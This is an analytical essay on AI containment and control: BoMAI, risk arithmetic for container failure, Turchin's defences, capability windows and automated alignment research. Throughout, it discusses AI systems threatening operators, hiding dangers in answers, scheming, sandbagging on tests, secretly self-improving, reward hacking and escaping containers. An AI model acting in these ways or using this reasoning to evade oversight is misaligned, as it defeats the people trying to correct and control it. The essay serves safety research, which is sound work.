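The safety theorem also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that *isn't* benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one. This seems plausible, but nobody has proved it. Cohen and colleagues support it by reporting that among successful programs on a public set of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. That is rather thin evidence, since none of those programs had to distinguish a room from the world outside it. Setting β very low also penalizes the true model severely,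 because that model needs some memory too. Its initial weight becomes tiny, and the agent may need much more experience to learn it.

Even where the theorem applies, the agent is indifferent to the outside world and takes no care to avoid harming it. It has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this manageable, because people can discover bad answers and improve their methods. They are more concerned about blackmail, in which the agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and would have no reason to cancel the threat afterwards. They reply that the agent can do damage only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. This works when the operator recognises the threat, but not when an answer looks useful and contains a hidden danger.

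BoMAI's containment depends on both the closed room and the agent's goal, which is limited to reward in the current episode. If a message could leave the room during an episode, outside help might increase the current reward, and the agent would again have a reason to seek it. The room alone isn't enough, because the operator eventually leaves with whatever the agent has written. As with the counterfactual oracle, an AI with another aim could accept a low reward to pursue it. The theorem excludes such an AI because BoMAI is defined to maximize only reward in the current episode, but a neural network trained with the same rewards might develop a different goal.

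*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) describes several diverse superintelligences that check one another's work through a shared submission system, with no way to talk to each other directly or to people. The protocol depends on how the AIs behave inside their boxes, but it also assumes that they are strictly isolated, so it can't show that isolation is possible.

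For now, BoMAI exists only in a mathematical model. Even there, the guarantee applies only from some episode onwards, and the theorem does not specify which one. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early episodes would be safe too, because the agent would learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. An operator in the room would have to rely on that argument and could not check whether the agent had yet stopped seeing a use for the outside world.

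## How long the containment has to last

BoMAI's guarantee begins at some unknown episode and then lasts forever, whereas critics expect most real containers to hold at first and fail later. How much this difference matters depends on whether a container must never fail or only has to hold for a few years.

### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy compares lasting control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he said that developers would have to write the most complex software ever without bugs on their first try, and then keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. He said they might do a good job with the next few models, but the models would keep improving, modifying themselves and interacting with malicious people. He made the same comparison on the podcast The Great Simplification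 (2026). *Designing for perpetual control* quotes a version of it in which every new iteration of the AI must be just as safe as the last.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break Yampolskiy's argument into premises. One unstated premise is that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Another, which he did state, is that a self-modifying AI can always store parts of its code in its environment, which makes lasting guarantees about it impossible. If the code has to be stored outside the container, this premise assumes that the AI has already escaped, though it is a reasonable worry about an AI that isn't contained.

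The comparison with perpetual motion is also too strong. A machine that creates energy can't run for even a second, whereas Yampolskiy told Fridman that people "can definitely keep up for a while". And a container doesn't have to be free of bugs, because many bugs don't let anything out. A better comparison might be a wheel that friction slowly stops, in which case the important question is how much friction there is.

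### How yearly risks add up

Let *p*ₜ be the chance that a container fails in year *t*, given that it has held until then. The chance that it lasts *n* years is

S(*n*) = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

As *n* grows without limit, the product stays above zero if the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite and falls to zero if it is infinite, provided no *p*ₜ equals 1. This is because 1 − *p* is very close to *e*⁻ᵖ when *p* is small, so multiplying the factors amounts to adding the risks in the exponent. The years don't have to be independent, because each *p*ₜ already takes the earlier years into account.

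If the risk of failure stays at 1 per cent a year, the sum of the yearly risks is infinite, so the container is certain to fail eventually. It has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years.

If the risk of failure is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the yearly risks add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 per cent. The container then has about a 98 per cent chance of never failing. So failure isn't certain even if the risk never reaches zero.

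Anyone who says that a container must fail eventually still has to say how soon, because even certain failure may be very far off. Suppose the risk of failure is 1 per cent in the first year, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third, and so on. These risks add up to infinity, so the container is certain to fail eventually. But it has a 95 per cent chance of lasting a century and an 87 per cent chance of lasting a million years, and its chance of surviving doesn't fall to one half for nearly 10³⁰ years.

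### Whether the risk rises or falls

If developers keep putting more capable AIs into the same container, the yearly risk should rise, which is worse than either case above. Suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent and doubles each year. The container then has about a 49 per cent chance of still holding after six years, 18 per cent after seven, and zero after eight. Yampolskiy has this situation in mind. The risk might stop rising once the AI can find every flaw, but failure would still be certain eventually if the risk stayed at that level.

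For the risk to fall, the keepers would have to stop upgrading the AI, or improve the container faster than they upgraded the AI. Their estimate of the risk may also fall as they learn that the container is better than they feared. If a new container has an even chance of being completely sound, and otherwise has a 10 per cent chance of failing each year, its risk in the first year is 5 per cent and its chance of never failing is 50 per cent. After ten years without a failure, the keepers can put the next year's risk at 2.6 per cent, and after twenty at 1.1 per cent, because a bad container would probably have failed by then. They would have to start counting again if they replaced the AI with a more capable one.

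*AI Safety* (2024) offers three reasons to doubt that safety will pull ahead:

- *Bottlenecking*: every safety measure depends at some point on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a switch that cuts the power.
- *Perfection barrier*: very good safety means making sure that certain things never happen, while causing harm can be crude and still succeed.
- *Equilibrium fluctuation*: if AI strengthens both safety and harm, and the two are evenly matched, the advantage will swing at random between them.

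Each of these is a reason to think that the risk never shrinks to nothing. A fallible switch, for instance, keeps *p*ₜ above a fixed minimum, and any fixed minimum above zero makes the sum infinite. But the size of the minimum matters much more than whether there is one. A minimum of one in a million a year would, by itself, give a container about a 0.01 per cent chance of failing in a century. Random swings in the defenders' lead are more troubling, because one bad year may be enough for the container to fail, though they stop mattering if the average lead grows faster than the swings do.

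Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who has long argued that fears of AI catastrophe are overblown, expects countermeasures to keep up. According to Koçak and colleagues, he reasons that every technological breakthrough in history has led to countermeasures, and that people's own AI assistants will one day screen out persuasive messages from other AIs as a spam filter does. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly think that control can keep pace. However, keeping pace suggests a roughly constant risk, and even a constant risk of 1 per cent a year leaves only a 37 per cent chance that containment lasts a century. For containment to last for ever, the defenders would have to pull steadily ahead.

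LeCun has a better reply, which is that people can recover from failures. Koçak and colleagues find that he and Yampolskiy also differ on this point. If a container has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, but only one escape in a hundred does lasting damage, the chance of getting through a century without lasting damage is about 99 per cent. Such a low rate of lasting damage is plausible for today's systems, which people have so far been able to stop. It is much less plausible for a strongly superhuman AI, and that is the case where Yampolskiy's claim that there would be no second chance is strongest.

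Yampolskiy's remedy is a permanent worldwide ban on building general superintelligence. He said on The Great Simplification that "not doing things is very easy". But some government or company may break the ban in any given year, and those yearly risks would also have to add up to a finite total for the ban to have any chance of lasting forever. A ban might do better than a container if people could detect a breach early and stop it. Requiring perfection over unlimited time doesn't favour the ban, though, because no human institution meets that standard either.

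### Containment with an end date

The simplest way to keep the sum of the yearly risks finite is to stop running the AI. If its keepers run it for three years with a 1 per cent risk of escape each year and then delete it, the chance that it never escapes is 97 per cent, and no later year adds to the risk.

*Superintelligence 20*, from the reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, says he regards capability control as a short-term measure and thinks people will at some point want to select the motives of their AIs. Yampolskiy agrees that capability control is short-term. In *On Controllability of AI* he calls such methods "at best temporary", and in *The AI containment problem* he hopes that better confinement will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. The two camps therefore largely agree that the purpose of containment is to gain time, but they disagree about whether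 the extra time would be enough.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two demands that arguments about permanence tend to combine. "Permanent safety" means avoiding loss of control for ever, and "safety at all scales" means being able to move safely to ever more superintelligent systems. He thinks people could solve the alignment problem, in a sense worth caring about, without achieving either. For a container, permanent safety concerns *T*, the time it has to last, and safety at all scales concerns *S*, the systems it has to hold. Someone could keep one modest AI in a box for a century without achieving safety at all scales.

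In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would also solve the easier cases. This is a sound way to look for a solution, but failing to solve the worst case wouldn't show whether the easier ones can be solved. He adds that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the worst case. Even so, temporary containment could be enough if something else is ready to replace it by the time it ends.

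Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued in 2024 that safeguards need to hold only for early transformative AI.

### Turchin's reactor

In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) models AI containment on nuclear power stations. Engineers there keep the chain reaction steady and far below the level of an explosion, rather than trying to contain an explosion. The concrete around the reactor is there in case that control fails. Turchin thinks the people containing an AI should likewise hold it at a level of ability where it is useful but can't break its container from inside.

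He suggests that a safe level might be around "10 humans", the ability of ten people working together, and that anything above 1,000 humans could break most of the defences he describes. He calls the lower figure an intuitive bet, based on how many people a boss typically controls in a small organisation. That is a weak basis, because a boss doesn't usually have to contain employees who are trying to escape. Still, the idea of a safe operating level doesn't depend on those numbers.

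Turchin would also limit how often people use the AI. A self-driving car makes decisions constantly, so it can afford only about one fatal error in 3.6 billion seconds of driving. An oracle might solve the few problems that really need it in a thousand answers. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing disaster, the chance of getting through all of them safely is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Keepers could get more from a small number of runs by asking for tools instead of answers. Turchin's example is to run the oracle once and have it write a narrow program that searches for life-extending drugs. This saves runs, but Turchin does not account for the work of checking the program, which is a very long message and might do more than search for drugs.

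The calculation also assumes that each run carries its own small, independent risk. The risk may instead depend on a single fact about the AI. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI is both hostile and able to cause a disaster with its first answer, and otherwise no danger. The chance of getting through a thousand runs safely is again 90 per cent. Cutting the number of runs to a hundred raises that chance to 99 per cent in Turchin's version, but leaves it at 90 per cent in this one. Limiting runs may therefore do little to protect against a hostile AI, even though it protects well against accidents.

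Turchin recognises something like this limit. He thinks an oracle with an IQ of 100 could run a billion times without taking over the world, while one with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once. (He admits that IQ doesn't really extend that far.) Counting runs therefore helps most with systems in between.

Turchin's estimate for layered defences has a similar weakness. He assumes that about thirty measures each have a 90 per cent chance of failing, and multiplies these to get 0.9³⁰, or a 4 per cent chance that all of them fail. Getting this much safety from such weak measures depends on their failures being independent, as it does with a committee of guards. Turchin doesn't expect the whole system to hold a superintelligence, and writes that confinement "cannot work infinitely long".

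Stopping the AI also doesn't stop the effects of answers it has already given. Turchin borrows an example from the science fiction writer Stanisław Lem, in which an AI changes the recipe for toothpaste because it has calculated that the new one will slowly lower human fertility and so reduce the strain on the environment. Keepers could delete that AI after a single answer and still suffer the consequences decades later. If containment is meant to end at some point, the period of risk lasts until the last harmful effect could appear, which may be long after the AI's last run.

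### The window

Temporary containment is worth having only if an AI becomes useful enough to matter at a lower level of ability than it needs to escape its container.

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a closely related range, which he calls the "sweet spot", where AI systems can radically improve people's ability to deal with the dangers of AI but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He says this range might not exist, because AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough. It might also be so narrow that developers pass through it before they can use it. Even if it is wide enough, developers might be unable to get the useful work out of their systems.

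Carlsmith's upper limit is higher than *E*, because an AI that can get out of its container can't necessarily overpower everyone outside. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got out of their containers, but people remained in charge of the world. So some models had already passed *E* for the containers their developers were using, although they were presumably far below it for a carefully built isolated machine. Anyone who says the window is still open should therefore specify which container they mean.

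Wentworth also argues, in the discussion under Carlsmith's essay, that the most capable AI a company could safely use if it did everything right may be very different from the most capable one it could safely use given its actual staff and habits. He doubts that any company of more than about ten people has ever done everything right in a new field. If he is right, the window engineers calculate will be wider than the actual one.

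### Whether usefulness and danger can come apart

Both *U* and *E* treat ability as a single number. Wentworth calls this an obvious oversimplification, though acceptable in a toy model, and Carlsmith agrees that it leaves things out. Real systems are good at some things and bad at others, so a more realistic picture would have at least two axes, one for skill at the work people want done and another for skill at escaping containment. The window would then be a region with plenty of the first skill and little of the second, and developers could partly steer towards it through their choice of training.

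For some work, it looks easy to build a useful AI that lacks the skills to escape. An AI that predicts the shapes of proteins could be far better at it than any chemist and contain no information about computer networks. But early transformative AI matters largely because it could automate research, including AI research, and that takes much the same skills as an escape. Such a system has to write software, find mistakes in other people's software and carry on after setbacks. Mozilla benefited from models that found hundreds of flaws in Firefox, and an AI could use the same skill against its container.

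The reading group on Bostrom's book considered whether developers could remove only an AI's dangerous skills. Its notes in *Superintelligence 13* include the question of whether the variety of an AI's abilities makes it easier or harder to weaken it by the right amount. One participant proposed a list of forbidden subjects, including programming languages and chip design, with a monitor to block any input or thought related to them. An AI restricted this way would need weeks to learn hacking if it reached the internet. Another participant objected that understanding structured programs is probably part of general intelligence. The proposal might suit a household robot, its intended use, but it would remove most of what people wanted from an AI for automating research.

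Developers can also widen the window by raising *E*. A better container does this without making the AI less skilled, but it may also raise *U* by making the AI's work less useful. An AI on a machine with no network connection has fewer ways to escape, but it also can't run experiments on a thousand other machines. Conversely, running many copies of an AI makes it more useful but may also give it more chances to escape, unless the developers keep the copies apart.

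There can probably be a gap between the two thresholds, but its size depends on the job. The gap is wide for narrow scientific work. For research on AI and computer security it could be small or even negative, and Carlsmith worries that AI may be able to automate capabilities research well before it can automate safety research. A system could then speed up the race before it could help make it safer.

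### Whether developers would notice the upper limit

Even a wide window helps little if developers can't tell where they are in it. To find *E* directly, they would have to put an AI in a container and see whether it gets out. This is fairly safe with a weak AI, but the most informative test is one in which the AI barely escapes. Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but now a system may be dangerous during the test.

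Developers could instead test the separate skills an escape needs, such as hacking practice targets or persuading volunteers, and infer from the results whether the AI could escape. But a failed test shows only that the AI didn't succeed with those tools at that time. It may do better with more computing power or better instructions, and an AI that wanted to escape would have a reason to do badly. On concealment, Turchin argues that an AI not yet superintelligent can improve itself secretly only by methods it can already invent and its keepers won't notice. If it built a working model of itself, for example, its use of computing power would more than double. Watching for such signs helps detect changes the AI makes inside the box, but doesn't help when the developers themselves install a more capable model.

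Capability also jumps from one model to the next. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives this length as 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives it as about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, released in February. METR revised its method in between, so the comparison is rough, but the length seems to have more than doubled in a single release. Three jumps of that size would take developers across a window in which length grows eightfold. They could be safely below the upper limit with one model and above it with the next, without ever having a model close enough to the limit to show that they were nearing it.

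Carlsmith also thinks people are right to be sceptical of any plan to race towards the limit and brake at the last moment. The developer might brake too late, and the race would have built up momentum. A cautious developer would stop well short of the estimated limit, so the usable window is narrower than the real one.

### From width to months

If task length grows by a factor of *W* between the lower and upper limits of the window, and doubles every *d* months, the window lasts

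*d* × log₂ *W* months.

Eight is 2³, so a factor of eight takes three doublings. If length doubles every four months, the window lasts a year.

In METR's figures of January 2026, the doubling time was about 196 days measured from 2019, but 89 days measured from 2024. Most later estimates are about four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (May 2026), gives 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's June post gives roughly four months.

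| Growth in task length across the window | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 8 times | 9 months | 12 months | 19 months |
| 100 times | 19 months | 27 months | 43 months |

The last row uses a factor of 100, the ratio between Turchin's two levels of 10 humans and 1,000 humans, although nobody knows how task length relates to his scale. Because growth is exponential, widening the window from a factor of 8 to a factor of 100 only slightly more than doubles how long it lasts.

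These figures assume a steady rate, but the rate may change during the window. An AI that can automate research can also speed up the development of its successors. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 20 per cent less time than the one before, three doublings would take 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 months, or a little under ten. If that pattern continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months. No real process could continue like that, but the example shows how little time a wide window might give.

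Developers can also slow down deliberately. Carlsmith suggests that if they can delay only for a limited time, they might do best to delay inside the window, when they have useful AI to work with. He adds that this limit may not be fixed, since practice with early pauses could make later ones easier. Yampolskiy mentioned in September 2026 that at least two leading companies had paused their most advanced work for a couple of weeks. A two-week pause would lengthen a one-year window by about 4 per cent.

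A year is also short compared with the time needed to build the container. Turchin estimates that a full version of his system might take hundreds or even thousands of people several years and cost billions of dollars, and that it could become obsolete immediately if a new form of AI appeared. Keepers who waited until the window opened would probably finish after it had closed. To finish in time, they would have to start before the AI existed and guess what it would be like.

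### Why task length is a poor guide to escape

Task length is a convenient measure because METR has tracked it for years, but it wasn't designed to measure how hard an AI is to contain. METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear goal, whereas the difficulty of escaping depends on the particular container. A careless configuration might let an AI out in a minute, but if the computer has no network cable, no amount of programming will let the AI escape through one. Other things being equal, an AI that can do a month's work unaided is more dangerous than one that can do an hour's, but a stronger container can easily outweigh that difference.

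The 50 per cent success rate is also wrong for this purpose. Suppose each escape attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. If the AI can make 500 independent attempts without anyone noticing, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If its keepers detect the first failed attempt and shut the AI down, its chance is 1 per cent. The AI's task length would be the same in both cases, even though the two containers give it very different chances of escape.

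Task length hardly measures persuasion, so an AI could be mediocre at long programming tasks and still be very good at persuading a guard. It also doesn't show whether an AI would try to get out, which depends on the AI's aims and instructions.

The measure is also least reliable for long tasks, where keepers would need it most. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks, and at least one model had already reached that level. If the upper limit of the window lies at tasks of several weeks or months, no existing test of this kind could show that a developer was approaching it.

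Hacking tests are more relevant to escape, and the AI Security Institute's 2026 results on its own hacking tasks were above the earlier trend. If the skills used in escapes are growing faster than those used in ordinary work, the window is shorter than the table suggests. It could also be longer, because the growing difficulty of defending a practice target against one year's models doesn't show how much a simpler container would have slowed them down. The most relevant measurement would be how close each new model comes to escaping the container its keepers plan to use, with skilled people helping it find a way out.

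## Whether contained early systems can make later ones safe

A container that will one day fail is worth building only if something better is ready to replace it. People who want to contain only early systems hope that those systems will do most of the work of producing the replacement, by discovering how to make stronger AIs safe without a container. Their plan rests on four premises:

- Contained systems can do the alignment research that stronger systems will need.
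- People can tell good research from bad.
- Developers will hold back stronger systems until the research is done.
- Methods that work on weaker systems will also work on the stronger ones.

The plan works only if all four premises are true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the plan would have a 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, chance of working. Someone could therefore think each premise likely and still expect the plan to fail.

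Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) makes the most careful case for the plan. His intermediate goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence would count as one. Carlsmith thinks it is probably much easier. People could then run many fast copies of the AI and leave much of the remaining work to them.

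In his earlier essay on AI for AI safety, Carlsmith explains the urgency with two feedback loops. Better AI speeds up work on making AI more capable, and safe access to better AI can speed up work on making it safe. If developers use AI heavily to improve capabilities while safety research still depends on a small number of slow humans, he expects safety to fall behind quickly. He admits that even a great deal of research at the level of the best humans might not be enough to align a superintelligence.

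### What automated researchers have done

The best evidence that AI can do some of this research comes from a study by Anthropic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to find ways of training bad behaviour out of small AI models. They chose ten failures:

- deception
- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
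- complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's refusals
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing
- power seeking
- hallucination, or making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

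Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, sent the model to a separate program for scoring and started on the next idea. The rules forbade agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger AI.

For each test, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

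*c* = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

An agent's overall score was the geometric mean of *c* over three to five tests. Because a geometric mean multiplies the values together, a method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero, so an agent couldn't do well by improving the model on only some of the tests. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another test that the agents had never seen.

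Chen and colleagues also gave 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, up to eight hours each to develop a method for the same tests. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The contest was unequal because the agents could learn from each result, while the humans had to submit their ideas without trying them out. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people design the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

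The researchers also tested how much the agents depended on resources that a container might restrict, by removing parts of their setup one at a time while they worked on sycophancy. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Removing the initial survey of the literature cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, and removing the forum where agents read one another's results cut it from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the results only hint that disconnecting such agents from the internet would do little to hamper their work if they had a good library, and that keeping the copies apart would hamper it more.

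The experiment closest to the early-systems plan used one AI to improve a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts, made over about 60 hours, scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on this kind of audit, so the result is weaker evidence than success on a test it had never tried to pass.

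The more serious limitation is that people had already identified and learned to measure all ten failures. If a new kind of failure appears only in a more capable system, the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only in tasks that last for days, which would make each experiment much slower. The researchers also caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

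### Research without a score

Much of alignment research has no score to improve, and someone has to decide which questions to ask and what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on this kind of work, using the central questions of two unpublished papers. Human researchers had submitted both papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the answers were not yet online. The agent, running on Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on model use and further computing power for experiments. Those researchers then graded its work as conference reviewers.

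They clearly rejected both results, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. In both runs, the agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half its model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

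Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Newer models could do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. But for now, the two studies suggest that AI agents can search well for a solution when someone else has defined success, and are much worse at defining success themselves.

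The result is mildly encouraging evidence that people can recognise bad research. The reviewers were confident in their verdicts, and AI reviewers that the agents consulted had found many of the same faults. But the human reviewers had spent months answering the same questions, whereas nobody has worked out how to align a superintelligence. Ordinary peer review is also much less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the acceptance decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again.

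### Wrong answers that look right

*The case against AI control research* (Wentworth, 2025) argues that plausible but wrong research is a greater danger than an early system escaping. It criticises AI control, which develops safeguards meant to work even if an AI is trying to defeat them. Control researchers worry mainly about *scheming*, in which an AI secretly and strategically pursues its own aims. Wentworth thinks 2 to 20 per cent is a sensible estimate of the chance of successful scheming by early transformative AI, but that most of the risk of catastrophe comes from later, stronger systems.

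In the story he considers most typical, a company asks its early AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces an answer that looks good but is wrong. The company can't test it on a superintelligence without risking everyone's life, so it believes the answer and builds one. The early AI never escapes or tries to deceive anyone, so a perfect container would have made no difference.

Wentworth expects such answers because developers train AIs partly on people's judgements of their work, and those judgements have predictable biases. Training therefore favours work that appeals to those biases, and it is often easier to find an argument that satisfies a few researchers than to solve their problem. Mistakes are easier to detect in mathematics and programming, so an AI might make real discoveries in those fields while producing what Wentworth calls "slop" about alignment.

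Shlegeris replied that preventing early systems from escaping or sabotaging research is valuable in almost any scenario. He wasn't persuaded that control should get less than about 20 per cent of AI safety research effort. He also said that control isn't a complete plan, and that it includes getting useful work from AIs that are trying to withhold it. His reply and Wentworth's argument are compatible, since containment can be necessary without being the hardest part. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their main disagreement but had not debated it. They disagreed about how likely early scheming is and how hard it is to fix.

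Another commenter tried to settle the priorities with a calculation. It assumed that early AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence a 99 per cent chance, and that a billion dollars of research multiplies the odds of surviving either one by about 2.7. Without that research, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9 per cent. Spending the billion on control raises it to 0.96 per cent, while spending it on aligning superintelligence raises it to 2.4 per cent.

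The commenter concluded that both kinds of research were worth funding, but on these figures alignment research gains about 25 times as much, which favours Wentworth. The comparison depends heavily on the 99 per cent figure. If both dangers were equally likely, the two kinds of research would gain the same amount. The comparison also treats them as separate, whereas the point of containing early systems is to have those systems do the alignment research.

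### How a safe AI could still mislead its reviewers

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have developed a similar worry in more detail. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even if the AIs doing the research are not scheming, people could become falsely confident that the next system is safe, because they would have to combine many imperfect studies into one judgement.

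In one example, ten papers each give evidence that the next system isn't scheming, but all of them depend on the same uncertain assumption. Anyone who treats the papers as independent will be too confident, even if no single paper contains a mistake. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that a new AI is scheming. Each paper reports a test that a safe AI always passes and a scheming AI passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1 per cent.

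Now suppose all the papers assume the same theory of how AIs behave. The theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, a scheming AI passes every test. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is still about 9 per cent, and another hundred papers based on the theory would hardly reduce it. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI have the same training and may make the same mistakes. The copies could also write papers much faster than people can check them.

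Carlsmith agrees that evaluation is one of the main obstacles, but thinks it is much harder for some research than for other research. He distinguishes three cases:

- Sometimes researchers only have to improve a number, as the Anthropic agents did.
- Much alignment research is like ordinary science, in which people judge a theory by experiments and mathematics. Experiments on AI are also unusually fast, and researchers can look inside the models.
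- Conceptual research, such as devising an overall safety strategy, is harder to judge because people can mostly only think and argue about it. He compares it with philosophy and predictions about the distant future.

He hopes to use AI for experimental work first, and then use the results to get better at judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent discoveries in string theory out of an AI's training data. They could then ask physicists from other fields to judge the AI's work on the same problems, with help from other AIs that argue for and against it. The method would be unreliable if the physicists often accepted wrong answers, but if they usually reached the known results, people would have some reason to trust it on problems where nobody knows the answer.

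Such experiments would be useful, but they don't remove the gap that Wentworth describes. People can measure how well a method works only on questions they can eventually answer by other means. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly check whether the method also works on the rest. They don't consider this hopeless, and recommend studying how skills carry over from easy tasks to hard ones. Physicists can usually correct an error by doing another experiment, but a wrong conclusion about alignment could lead people to release a dangerous AI before they discovered the mistake.

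If the contained AI is scheming, people need even better ways to judge its work. Carlsmith notes that a reviewer who catches honest mistakes may miss deliberately hidden ones. A scheming AI could also withhold its best ideas, leaving people with research that is correct but not very useful. He regards using such an AI for alignment research as frightening and at most a temporary measure. Using it would be safest for work that people can check by experiment or proof without trusting the AI.

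### Whether faster research closes the gap

Even good alignment research has to finish before developers build the systems that need it. A critic in the discussion under Wentworth's essay argued that contained AI won't help with this, because people will use it to speed up the development of superintelligence at least as much as alignment research. Shlegeris answered that the same objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, though he didn't claim that this made the objection wrong.

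A simple model shows what is right about the objection. Suppose that, without help from AI, the necessary alignment research would take *A* years and a dangerous superintelligence would arrive in *C* years. If AI speeds up the alignment research by a factor *a* and the development of superintelligence by a factor *c*, developers need to pause for

*D* = *A*/*a* − *C*/*c* years.

During the pause, they would stop making AI more capable but continue to use the systems they had for alignment research. If *A* is ten and *C* is five, the pause varies a good deal with how much AI helps each side:

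| Speed-up of alignment research | Speed-up of superintelligence | Pause needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 years |
| 10 times | 10 times | 6 months |
| 5 times | 10 times | 18 months |
| 1.5 times | 10 times | 6 years and 2 months |

If AI speeds up alignment research and the development of superintelligence equally, superintelligence still arrives first, as the critic said. But developers would then need to pause for only six months instead of five years. A short pause is presumably easier to arrange than a long one, so an equal speedup can still help. AI makes matters worse if it speeds up alignment research only slightly and the development of superintelligence a lot, as in the last row.

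There are reasons to expect something like the last row. A commenter under *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that developers can measure progress on capabilities by objective results such as revenue, while people have to judge alignment partly by opinion. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make an AI more capable and try again. Companies already report using AI to build AI. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. They also note that the company's 81-page safety document for the model doesn't mention this work.

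### Competition and calls to slow down

In the Hinton Lectures in late 2026, Christiano, who proposed the encrypted box in 2010, said there was a high risk of AI systems taking over within three years. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He thinks people will probably be more careful than that, but still considers the risk exceptionally high, with some of it falling within the next six to twelve months.

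Christiano admits that no model or set of similar past events supports these numbers, and that other people could reasonably choose quite different ones. He argues more specifically for urgency, because he expects AI to begin automating AI research and to make progress much faster within a year or two. He also thinks that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and will cheat or lie to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, the systems meant to do alignment research may share the problem they are working on.

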